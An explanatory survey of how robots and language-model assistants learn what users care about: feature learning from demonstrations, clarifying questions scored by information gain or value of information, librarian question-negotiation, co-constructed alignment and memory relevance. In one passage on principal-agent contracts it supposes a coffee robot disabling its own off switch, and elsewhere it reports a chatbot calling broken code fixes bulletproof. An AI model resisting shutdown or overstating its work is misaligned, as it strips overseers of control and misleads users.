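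Bobu and colleagues tried the same idea on full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm by hand. When people steered the coffee around a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for, confidence was correctly low. But when the demonstrations began from a different position, some of the routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently inferred from those routes that people wanted to protect the laptop.

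A missing feature can go undetected if a known one varies with it, just as nobody could tell gentleness from slowness when every gentle drive was slow. A longer list of features doesn't necessarily help, because the more a robot's features can explain, the more easily it will mistake a missing feature for slight clumsiness by the user.

### Teaching the missing feature

Low confidence shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it. Two years later, Bobu and colleagues had the robot respond to low confidence by asking the user to teach it a new feature, separately from how much that feature matters. To teach distance from the laptop, the user holds the robot's arm directly above the laptop, then moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The researchers call this movement a *feature trace*.

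The feature always falls from the start of a trace to its end, so each pair of positions gives one comparison. A trace of 31 positions, about the average in the experiments, gives 465 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to positions instead of chatbot answers.

An expert needed only four traces to teach simple features such as distance from the laptop. Twelve newcomers, all with technical backgrounds, taught features in a simulator because of the pandemic, and their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature and a newcomer taught it, the final reward function was more accurate than one a network learned from expert demonstrations alone. This advantage disappeared when newcomers had to teach all the features.

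The newcomers also taught only what the researchers told them to teach. People may find it harder to work out for themselves what the robot is missing, and if it is missing "comfort", they may not know where to start the trace.

Some researchers don't use a list of features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a network directly on all three kinds of teaching, so a user can teach the robot a task nobody planned for. But a robot without named features can't tell the user which feature it is unsure about.

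### Indifference or inattention

People can fail to teach a feature even when it is on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who guides a robot arm across a cluttered table to show it how to carry coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care how close the arm gets to the laptop, or she may have had too much else to think about.

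In their model, the probability that she demonstrates a route $\tau$ is

$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i a_i w_i \phi_i(\tau)\right)$

where $w_i$ is the weight she gives to feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how much attention she pays to it while demonstrating. Only the product $a_i w_i$ affects what she does. A weight of 2 with no attention produces the same demonstrations as a weight of zero, so the robot can't distinguish the two however many times she repeats the task in the same way.

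An AI system that learns from demonstrations can work out which features to ask about. People keep a feature fairly constant when they are controlling it, so a feature that varies widely between demonstrations is probably one the person neglected. How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies in each case. They then use Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features.

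The robot names those features and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real arm, 12 people gave demonstrations in three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot's attempt, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The explanation raised the score of what the robot learned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt. These effects were small and depended on the program having information about which feature to give weight to in the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues gave it that information in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

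The explanations changed what people did, but not always helpfully. When the robot asked about its distance from the person, people became careless about the laptop, and the distance they kept from it varied more than three times as much as it did without guidance. People also interpreted the request in two ways. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some showed it an acceptable working distance, while others kept the cup as far away as they could.

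### Sorting the features

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already struggled to give them. In the follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two routes at a time and asks which they prefer.

One of their test cases is again a robot carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. The test case has eight candidate features: the robot's distance from the laptop and from the person, its height above the table, the tilt of the cup, and its distance from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen. Suppose that in the demonstrations the user was careful about every feature that mattered except the distance from the person. Before asking anything, the robot sorts the features and adjusts its belief about each weight.

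| Group | Features | Belief about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | laptop, height, tilt | the estimate from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | person | flat, with no value favoured |
| Irrelevant | apple, bowl, fork, marker | close to zero |

The robot discards its estimate for the person because that estimate is worse than having none. If the cup happened to pass close to her a few times, the demonstrations may suggest that she likes hot coffee near her. A standard program starts from that estimate and uses its first questions to correct it.

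A language model, GPT-5.2, decides which features are irrelevant. It judges each feature ten times, and the majority wins. The size of the majority then determines how firmly the robot holds the weight near zero:

$\lambda = c \, \tilde{\tau}$

Here $\lambda$ is the precision of the belief (1 divided by its variance, so higher means firmer), $c$ is the share of votes for "irrelevant", and $\tilde{\tau}$ is the median precision among the well-taught features. After a unanimous vote for "irrelevant", the robot is about as sure that the fork doesn't matter as it is about a typical well-taught feature. After a six-to-four vote for "irrelevant", the belief is 60% as firm as after a unanimous one.

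### Choosing the next question

The robot next looks for the pair of routes whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty about the weights most. The expected reduction, called the *information gain*, is

$I = H(w) - E_q[H(w \mid q)]$

where $q$ is the user's answer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

Suppose the robot is sure that the weight on distance from the laptop is 2. The weight on distance from the person is equally likely to be 2, meaning she wants the cup kept away, or −2, meaning she wants it within reach. The robot can ask her to compare route B with any of three versions of route A.

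| Route A, compared with B | Chance she picks A if the weight is 2 | Chance if it is −2 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit farther from the laptop | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| 1 unit farther from the person, 1 nearer the laptop | 50% | 2% | 0.26 bits |
| 1 unit farther from the person | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

The robot can't be certain how she will answer the question about the laptop, but it would learn nothing about the weight in doubt from either answer. The question about the person alone is the most informative. Nobody has to program the robot to ask about the person, because the flat belief already makes those questions score highest.

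The robot can also tell her what it is unsure about and add, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The program then assumes that she ignores everything else. If she does, the question that involves both the person and the laptop is worth 0.47 bits instead of 0.26, because her concern for the laptop no longer affects the answer.

Information gain differs from the value of information, which counts only information that could change which action is best. If the laptop and the person are on the same side of the table, a route that avoids one may avoid both, in which case nothing she says about the person will change what the robot does today. Her answer could still matter tomorrow, when she sits somewhere else. A robot that will work in many situations has reason to learn the weights, but it may use up some of her patience on distinctions that never affect a route.

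### What the questions achieved

Merker and colleagues ran simulations of the coffee task and of a similar one in which the robot carries a sharp utensil near a stove. In each task, the demonstrations left one or two of the four relevant features underspecified, for 20 cases in all. They scored the robot by the true value of the 20 routes it rated highest. On average, the robot scored 13.0% higher with the adjusted belief than with standard questioning after 5 questions, and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 questions in a stove case where the underspecified features were the distance from the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

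Much of the improvement seems to have come from discarding bad evidence. A version that only held the irrelevant features near zero did better than standard questioning but worse than the full method. When a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen, standard questioning still left the knife much closer to a cat if the demonstrations had neglected the cat.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, with and without the adjusted belief and with and without explanations. The adjusted belief and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, by similar amounts, and they reinforced each other. This makes sense because the belief leads the robot to ask about the neglected feature, and the explanation leads the person to focus on it when answering.

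Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. People who answered questions reported less physical effort (3.8) than participants who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study (31.7).

Even so, explanations didn't significantly change which version people preferred or how well they felt the questions covered what mattered. Some liked being told which feature to focus on, but others felt constrained. One person wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest, and another had "liked balancing" the features.

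Their complaint points to a weakness in the method. A person who compares only the distances from herself will tend to pick the farther route whether that distance matters to her slightly or more than anything else, so her answers don't show how to balance it against the laptop. In the simulations with one underspecified feature, the robots that used explanations improved quickly at first and then got worse. The program limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the person grew, the weights on the well-taught features shrank, although nobody had said that the laptop mattered less. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected feature, but they haven't tested when to do it.

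The researchers told participants the four objectives, supplied simulated demonstrations, and gave the robot the correct sorting of the features. The study is good evidence that people can convey a known goal by answering targeted questions, but it doesn't test whether the robot would have found out what they personally cared about.

### When the first sorting is wrong

Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the sorting carry over into the robot's belief. How much harm they do depends on the error.

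The mildest error is to classify a well-taught feature as underspecified, which makes the user answer a few unnecessary questions. The program did this in some of the coffee simulations, for example when the demonstrations had neglected only the height above the table. The robot discarded a good estimate and began with a lower score, which recovered as answers came in.

Classifying a neglected feature as well taught is worse, because the robot then keeps a bad estimate and has little reason to ask about it. This could happen if the laptop stood in the same far corner during every demonstration. Its distance from the arm might hardly vary, and the program would treat that consistency as the demonstrator's deliberate choice.

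The most serious problem arises when the language model rules out something that matters to the user. Suppose the bowl on the table is an heirloom. Merker and colleagues instruct the model to call a feature relevant only if a "typical human" would expect a robot that ignored it to cause obvious trouble often, and to answer "irrelevant" when in doubt. The model will probably rule out the bowl, which is sensible for most bowls. The robot then has little reason to compare routes that differ in their distance from the bowl, and its explanation directs the user's attention to something else. If she notices the bowl anyway and picks the route that stays farther from it, the program attributes her choice entirely to the feature the robot named, and so treats it as evidence about how far to stay from the person.

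Without the explanation, her answers could gradually overturn the belief that the bowl doesn't matter, because the robot keeps that feature's weight near zero but doesn't fix it there. The explanation makes her answers more informative about one feature, but it also prevents them from correcting the list.

Language models do make such errors. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark which of the robot's measurements were relevant to instructions for a similar coffee task. When the instructions were clear, such as to stay away from the laptop, it found all the relevant measurements, but 21% of those it marked were irrelevant. When they were ambiguous, such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant measurements, and 47% of those it marked were irrelevant. Newer models may well do better on clear instructions, but "Stay away" alone doesn't give any model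 enough information to determine what the user means.

Hwang and colleagues also found a way to make such errors less harmful. Deleting every measurement that the language model labelled irrelevant worked poorly, because the robot could never recover one that it needed. It worked better to keep all the measurements and penalise the reward function for responding to the supposedly irrelevant ones. Evidence from the demonstrations could then outweigh the model's labels.

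As another safeguard, Merker and colleagues suggest in their earlier paper that a robot could first name the features it is uncertain about and ask the user whether they matter. Her answer would show whether she didn't care about a feature or had overlooked it. But asking would protect the heirloom only if the robot also mentioned features that the language model had already ruled out, and a user who has to confirm that forks and apples don't matter may soon stop reading the questions.

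Users can also change the list of features themselves. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that revises its list when someone objects in ordinary words. A language model can add a missing feature, remove an irrelevant one, or correct one that is too specific or too general. In the paper's example, a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model adds the laptop, broadens that to all electronics, and removes the bowl.

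Widening a feature matters because people object to the specific case in front of them. In simulated tests that required broadening a feature, a rival method that could only add features scored 0.59 out of 1, though it scored perfectly where adding was enough. The user can now directly add something to the list. But the language model decided that the bowl no longer mattered, even though she had said nothing about it. She can object to that too, once she has seen the robot carry coffee over the bowl.

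## Settling what is relevant in conversation with the user

A user who shouts at a robot about her laptop gives it a relevant fact that its designers and training data left out. Reference librarians have relied on this kind of exchange for much longer. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes how librarians find out what a reader needs, and researchers who train chatbots still cite it.

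### Why a request seldom states the need

Taylor interviewed librarians at specialised libraries, who told him that people seldom begin by asking for what they want. One reader asked for an address from a directory, and the request developed into a search on moulds. Another wanted to check that a place existed and turned out to need information about rat repellents.

According to Taylor, a need passes through four stages before it reaches the librarian. It starts as a vague dissatisfaction that the person may not be able to put into words (the *visceral* need). It becomes a rambling description in her head (the *conscious* need), and then a clear statement of what she doesn't know (the *formalized* need). Finally, she recasts it as something she thinks the library can supply (the *compromised* need). The traveller with the expired passport did this when she needed to get on a plane the next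 day but typed "passport renewal", the sort of phrase that search engines handle well.

People also find it hard to describe something they don't know, and Taylor suspects that they ask narrow questions partly because they are ashamed of their ignorance.

The librarian tries to work back from the compromised need. Taylor lists five things to find out: the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the request fits the library's filing system, and what kind of answer the person would accept. He thinks the purpose is probably the most important. People who can't define what they want "can discuss why they need it", and a librarian who knows the purpose can apply the decision test on the reader's behalf. If the traveller had mentioned her flight, a librarian would have thought of the same-day passport office at once.

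Taylor admitted that nobody had figures on any of this. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some for a modern equivalent of the reference desk. Three junior researchers spent two weeks using a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature in many steps and writes a report with citations. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which these researchers reworded a request after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final wording added information missing from the first. The first wording lacked limits such as a period or place in 45% of the 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The sample excludes requests that nobody reworded, so it can show what people tend to leave out but not how often they leave something out.

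### When a question is worth asking

An assistant can't ask about everything that might matter. Suppose a user wants a restaurant, and the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance she is vegetarian. A steakhouse is worth 10 to a meat eater and 0 to a vegetarian, and a mixed restaurant is worth 7 to either. If the assistant acts at once, it should pick the steakhouse, which is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ on average. If it asks first, it can send meat eaters to the steakhouse and vegetarians to the mixed restaurant, for an average of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 7 = 9.4$.

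The answer is therefore worth 1.4, and the assistant should ask if the user's time and annoyance amount to less than that. This value of information is calculated as it was at the pedestrian crossing, except that the information comes from a person instead of a sensor. If the mixed restaurant were worth 10 to everyone, the assistant would recommend it whatever she said, so her answer would be worth 0.

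*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead scores questions by information gain, as the kitchen robot did when it chose which routes to compare. The two measures can differ even on a single question.

| Chance that she is vegetarian | Uncertainty the answer removes | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.4 |
| 30% | 0.88 bits | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.5 |
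| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.6 |

The user's answer is most informative when the chance that they are vegetarian is 50%, but it is most valuable at 30%, where the assistant has no reason to prefer either restaurant. The answer removes the same amount of uncertainty at 20% as at 80%, but it is worth more than twice as much at 20%. This is because a wrong guess at 20% sends a vegetarian to a steakhouse, while a wrong guess at 80% only gives a meat eater a slightly worse dinner.

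Rare facts can be worth asking about if the stakes are high. Suppose one diner in 50 has a severe nut allergy, and the steakhouse fries everything in nut oil, so eating there is worth −200 to her. Without asking, the assistant should now choose the mixed restaurant for everyone, which is worth 7. If it asks, it averages 9.94, so the question is worth 2.94, even though 49 of 50 diners will say no.

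The value of asking also depends on how the question is worded. If the assistant asks only whether she has "any preferences", perhaps half of vegetarians will think to mention their diet. The other half still end up at the steakhouse, so the value of asking falls from 1.4 to 0.7.

An assistant can sometimes avoid asking whether she eats meat by recommending the steakhouse and saying it has assumed she does. This gives her only a few more words to read, and it works well while she can still change her mind, but badly once the assistant has paid a deposit. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating an answer as equally useful at any stage of a task.

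### Whether language models ask

To ask a good question, a model has to recognise that something is missing and work out what it is. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) mainly tested the second ability. It removed one necessary fact from each of a large set of problems and had models choose from a list the question that would recover it. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many she has now. It should ask how many she started with.

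The harder problems involve logic puzzles about a person's traits, or plans for stacking blocks when the model isn't given every block's position. In some block problems, the best plan is the same whatever the missing fact is, so the correct choice is to ask nothing.

| | Logic | Planning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% |
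| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% |
| Ordinary search program | 99.8% | 94% | 100% |

The mathematics problems had few facts to choose from, which may be why the models did so well on them. On logic, the models struggled to choose the right question to ask even for puzzles they could solve. When Li and colleagues counted only the puzzles that a model could solve with nothing missing, its accuracy at choosing the question hardly changed. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but solving a problem and noticing what information is missing may well remain separate skills.

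The search program in the last row works through the possibilities in order. It performs so well because the list contains every fact that could matter, but nobody has such a list for a request about dinner.

Wen and colleagues tested requests closer to real ones. They took questions from three benchmarks for research agents and removed the kinds of information that their junior researchers had left out. For instance, a question about "non-aspirin NSAIDs" became one about "pain relievers". They gave the full and incomplete versions to three agents, one of them running GPT-5.4. Answers to the incomplete versions covered significantly less of what the full question asked for. The agents often did not notice that information was missing, and when they did, they often continued without asking for it.

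Citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so the report would look sound to someone who didn't know what was missing. The agents' search terms also drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. When the user leaves something out, what counts as relevant depends largely on the training text.

Agents could avoid many of these failures by asking the user. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents would succeed on about 15 percentage points more tasks with underspecified goals if they received the information they request. Without clarification, agents did worse when part of the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. With the estimated effect of clarification, they did better when part was missing. This may be because an ambiguous goal gives an agent enough information to proceed, so it is less likely to ask for what it needs. Clarification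 helped much less with constraint violations, presumably because an agent that doesn't suspect a constraint won't ask about it.

### Training models to ask

Ordinary chatbot training discourages questions. If people or a reward model compare single replies, a reply that attempts the task usually looks more helpful than one that asks for details. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed what the training rewards. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The program then scores the whole conversation:

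$R = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the result meets the user's goal, the middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is another model's rating of qualities such as engagement. A question can now earn a high score because the user's answer makes a better result possible.

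In one example, a user wanted code that splits a text file into words. The untrained model's code also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its code passed all the tests.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 11% to 16.5%. Telling the untrained model to ask questions raised accuracy to 12.5%. They also measured how often the trained model asked for clarification on questions that people had labelled ambiguous or clear.

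| | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 16% | 10% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 53% | 28% | 25 |

The last column, which works like the selectivity measure from the car wash test, shows that the training did more than make the model ask more questions. But the number of unnecessary questions nearly tripled. If only one request in ten is ambiguous, the value of a needed answer must be more than five times the burden of a question for users to benefit overall.

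In a study with 201 people who wrote blog posts and similar documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another complained that it had asked for information she had already given. The version that was only prompted to ask questions was worse in this respect, and one person said it kept repeating the same questions.

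Later work tries to make models ask more selectively. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. Their training method gives a model one reward for asking when the request is ambiguous and answering when it isn't, and a separate one when the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. Replies to vague questions seldom raise that probability.

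Asking users more questions doesn't always help, even when they answer. In tests on programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, because the extra answers filled the model's context with material it couldn't use. HiL-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, penalises both asking too many questions and failing to ask when it matters.

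Most of this training and testing relies on simulated users, which have a definite goal and can usually answer a question about it. Taylor's readers often had neither a clear goal nor a ready answer.

### Values that take shape during use

The restaurant calculation assumes that whether the user is vegetarian was settled before anyone asked. Taylor thought needs are less settled than this. He called an inquiry "open-ended, negotiable, and dynamic", and one of the students whose searches he studied had to change the question when the available sources couldn't answer it.

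*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from needs to values. It argues that what matters to people depends on their situation and experience, and often becomes clear only when something goes wrong. Users and systems therefore keep working out alignment together, which the paper calls *co-construction*. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, similarly describes alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents".

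Arzberger and colleagues recruited 12 people from several disciplines who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, participants kept "misalignment diaries" of occasions when a model's response didn't fit the situation. They recorded what they had wanted, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it turned out. They then met in four workshops of about three hours each to discuss what had been at stake and imagine better ways of dealing with such responses.

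Few of the entries resembled the ethical violations that people usually associate with misalignment. Many were plain failures, such as invented sources or code fixes that ChatGPT called bulletproof but that didn't work. Others concerned relevance. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked how to protect distressed interviewees, and the model suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would be untrue to her research approach. A few participants reported no misalignment.

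The participants mostly responded by rewording their prompts, in one case with "a bit of angry wording". In the workshops they came up with a wider range of roles, which Arzberger and colleagues group into four:

- A *calibrator* adjusts the model's behaviour, for example with a slider that trades one value against another.
- A *sensemaker* finds out what perspective the model takes, perhaps from a world map that shows where its sources come from.
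- A *boundary setter* decides when not to use the model.
- A *community steward* works with others on shared habits and rules for using it.

The boundary setter is the most unusual of these, because most alignment research assumes that people will use the system. One group, which worked with vulnerable people, saw withdrawal as a deliberate choice in line with their values. They asked whether a language model should have any part in the work.

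This is a small study of people from the researchers' own academic networks, and nobody built the tools the participants imagined. Participants in the workshops were also asked how they would like to take part in alignment, so it is unsurprising that they found ways to do so. Even then, many defaulted to expecting the system to improve instead of proposing something they could do themselves.

The diaries are also better evidence that using a model reveals people's values than that it forms them. The person who received American material on slavery may have wanted worldwide coverage from the start and not said so. To tell the difference, researchers would have to record what people cared about before they saw the model's answer.

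Whether conversation uncovers what people want or partly creates it affects when an assistant should ask a question. Suppose an assistant asks a contented meat eater whether she has considered giving up meat, and the question persuades her. By her old values, the steakhouse was worth 10 and the dinner she now gets is worth 7, so the question left her 3 worse off. By her new values, the steakhouse is worth 0 and the dinner is worth 7, so it left her 7 better off. The calculation can't determine which values to use. This problem arises only if conversation partly creates what people want, in which case someone has to decide which changes count as help.

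### Whether alignment requires language

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, makes a different case for conversation, namely that robust alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. The argument starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. When one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it, things can go wrong, as when a mechanic sells a car owner repairs she doesn't need. In outline, the argument runs:

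1. Principal-agent problems arise mainly because one party has information that the other lacks.
2. Aligning an AI system is a problem of this kind, with the system as the agent.
3. Solving such a problem takes some way of passing on information, and harder problems take richer ways.
4. Language is a uniquely rich way of passing on information, because people can combine known words into endless new messages.
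5. Therefore, robust alignment requires language.

LaCroix supports the first step with a game. One player thinks of a number, the other guesses it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. The players want exactly the same outcome, but the guesser will probably still get it wrong. Conversely, if the car owner knew everything the mechanic knows and does, she could write a contract that made honest work the mechanic's best choice.

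That last claim is the argument's weak point, because a contract works only if the principal can enforce it. The owner of a coffee robot might know exactly how much the robot values its own survival and still be unable to stop it from disabling its off switch. LaCroix grants that the economic model is idealised and that contracts need adequate incentives. The argument also has a gap before its conclusion, because another channel could be rich enough even if language is the richest.

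A second argument is that the fixed objectives of current AI systems resemble the rigid rules of early AI, which failed in situations nobody had foreseen. Learning the objective from behaviour is more flexible, but it is slow, and people's choices are ambiguous. A user who orders lentils ten times may be vegetarian, short of money or fond of lentils, and she can tell the system which in one word. Language also lets people give instructions about situations that haven't happened yet. Midas, for example, could have excluded food when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

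Language models seem an obvious way to meet the requirement for linguistic communication. LaCroix denied this in 2022, arguing that they produce plausible sentences without grasping their meaning, and that human readers supply the meaning. This objection has become harder to defend, because people now give models instructions in sentences that nobody has written before, and the models carry them out. If this isn't linguistic communication, then the argument for the requirement seems to need something less than linguistic communication.

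LaCroix claims that language is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. A buyer and seller of a house can understand each other perfectly and still want different prices.

### How much of this is negotiation

A user talking to an AI system is in a weaker position than a buyer or seller, who can negotiate because each can make an offer and walk away. One of Taylor's librarians compared dealing with a reader to a game of chess, and Taylor added that only the librarian knows the rules. Another told him, "We redefine the problem to match the search strategy."

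For an AI assistant, the company sets most of the rules. It decides the assistant's default behaviour, which options it offers, and how much of a burden a question is assumed to place on the user ($\lambda$ in the CollabLLM formula). These choices can favour some users over others. Suppose the burden of the restaurant question is set at 1.5. Asking everyone now yields $9.4 - 1.5 = 7.9$ on average, slightly less than the 8 from not asking, so an assistant that maximises the average will not ask. Meat eaters are each better off by 1.5 as a result, but vegetarians are each worse off by 5.5, because asking would have got them a dinner worth 7, minus 1.5 for the question. People with unusual needs therefore have to speak up for themselves, even when the company has no bad intentions. If the steakhouse paid the company a commission, the company would have a further reason not to have the assistant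 ask.

One argument for the word "negotiated" is that a user who can type whatever she likes isn't confined to the company's options. She can mention her diet before anyone asks, which a passenger with only a "hurry" button can't do. But this advantage over a list helps only if she realises that the assistant has assumed something, and reports like those Wen and colleagues studied give little sign of such assumptions.

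Users also get tired of questions. Several participants in Arzberger and colleagues' study said they wouldn't always want to correct a model or reflect on what went wrong, and one did not want to learn to write better prompts. Arzberger and colleagues accept that co-construction could shift work onto people who never asked for it. They recommend making it optional and inviting users to take part when the stakes are high or a response has violated their expectations. The restaurant calculation supports asking when the stakes are high, but someone still has to judge the stakes before the user has said anything. An assistant that stores the answers can ask less often, but its users give up some privacy.

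A harder problem is that users may not know what matters. Asking a junior researcher which technical term she means doesn't help if she has never heard any of the terms. Taylor's solution was to ask about the purpose of the request, which people can usually explain even when they can't specify the answer. Another solution is to show the user a quick draft. The junior researchers improved their requests after seeing an answer, so a draft may draw out more than a list of questions would. Neither method helps much if the draft contains a danger the user can't recognise.

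The system can also influence the answers. If it asks whether a user would prefer steak or burgers, a vegetarian may correct it, but someone undecided between meat and fish will probably pick one of the two. McKinlay and colleagues note that AI systems may shape people's values as well as act on them. In CollabLLM's training, the simulated user's goal stayed the same, so the model could not raise its task score by talking the user into an easier one. A company that trains on real users' satisfaction has no fixed goal to check against, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that satisfaction can be a badly misleading measure.

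Arguably, every question influences people, even a librarian's, and an assistant that guesses silently influences them more. That is a good reason to prefer questions to guesses, but some questions are better than others. A user can resist a question's influence more easily if she can see why the assistant is asking, reject all the options and find out later what it did with her answer. Conversations that allow this are closer to negotiation.

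A buyer has power over a seller, though, because the buyer can leave. Arzberger and colleagues' boundary setters can leave too, and the paper rightly counts this as a way of deciding what an AI system may affect. But one person who stops using an assistant hardly affects the company's defaults, and an employee whose firm requires it can't easily stop. Many users together can put more pressure on a company, which is a reason to take the community steward's role seriously. Arzberger and colleagues also insist that developers remain responsible for the harms and defaults of their systems, however much users contribute. People affected by a system they don't use, such as pedestrians, can't join the conversation or leave it.

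## Deciding which personal information an assistant should use

An assistant that remembers its users' answers doesn't have to repeat questions, such as whether they eat meat. But it has to work out which of the many things it remembers are relevant to each new request, and users may have shared some of that information in confidence.

### How assistants remember

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next, such as "is vegetarian". Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the usual design as very simple. The full list of notes goes into the hidden instructions that the language model reads at the start of each conversation, and the model decides what to do with them. (The evidence comes from people who got the assistants to reveal those instructions, so the details may have changed.)

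Other systems pick out a few notes for each request, usually by similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns the request and each note into long lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then compares the request $q$ with each note $m$:

$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\|q\| \, \|m\|}$

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and close to 0 if the texts have little to do with each other. The language model receives only the notes with the highest scores, or those above a set threshold.

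Suppose a woman asks her assistant to write a cover letter for a receptionist's job in Leeds and explain the gap in her work history. The assistant has a note that she took ten months off work in 2024 because of depression, and another that she is moving to Lisbon in June. The note about depression will probably score high because it mentions work and a long absence. The note about Lisbon will probably score low because it has almost nothing in common with the request. But the move matters a great deal under the decision test, because a receptionist has to work on site. Her depression might help explain the gap, but few people would want an assistant to tell a recruiter about it unasked.

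*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems retrieved a substantial number of notes even for questions that had nothing to do with the user's interests. For questions that only seemed to concern the user, one system's notes averaged about 80% similarity, although the answers didn't need them.

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) examined 497 facts that systems needed for requests that didn't ask about them directly. In 21% to 27% of cases, memory systems could recall the fact when asked but didn't use it when it was needed, compared with 11% to 16% for models that received everything. In 36% of the memory systems' failures, the fact never reached the model. In the rest, the model had the fact but didn't use it.

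### Missing a fact and misusing one

An assistant can ignore a fact that should change its answer, or it can use or disclose one that it should leave alone. Let $p$ be the probability that a fact belongs in the answer, $M$ the cost of missing it if it does, and $W$ the cost of using it if it doesn't. Leaving the fact out costs $pM$ on average, and using it costs $(1-p)W$, so the assistant should use it only if

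$p > \frac{W}{M + W}$

Suppose an assistant has a note that a user is vegetarian, and she asks for a recipe. Forgetting her diet might do 10 units of harm, while suggesting a needlessly meatless dish for her guests might do 1. The assistant should then use the note if there is more than a 9% chance that it applies. If wrongly telling a recruiter about her depression would do 90 units of harm, and wrongly leaving it out would do 10, the chance has to exceed 90%, so no single similarity threshold suits both notes.

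Pulipaka and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.6. On requests designed to make the assistants use irrelevant notes, the share of answers distorted by those notes fell from half to zero. But the assistants' failure rate on requests that needed a note rose from 20% to 97%.

*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the two errors separately. Each of its 1,500 test requests came with stored facts and an answer key specifying whether the model should ignore each fact, give it limited influence or let it determine the conclusion.

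| | Gave some fact too much influence | Gave some fact too little | Got every fact right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 38% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 62% | 15% |

The models ran without extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Most tended to use too much personal information rather than too little. When Cao and colleagues trained smaller models with two common methods, the models got better at avoiding one error but worse at avoiding the other.

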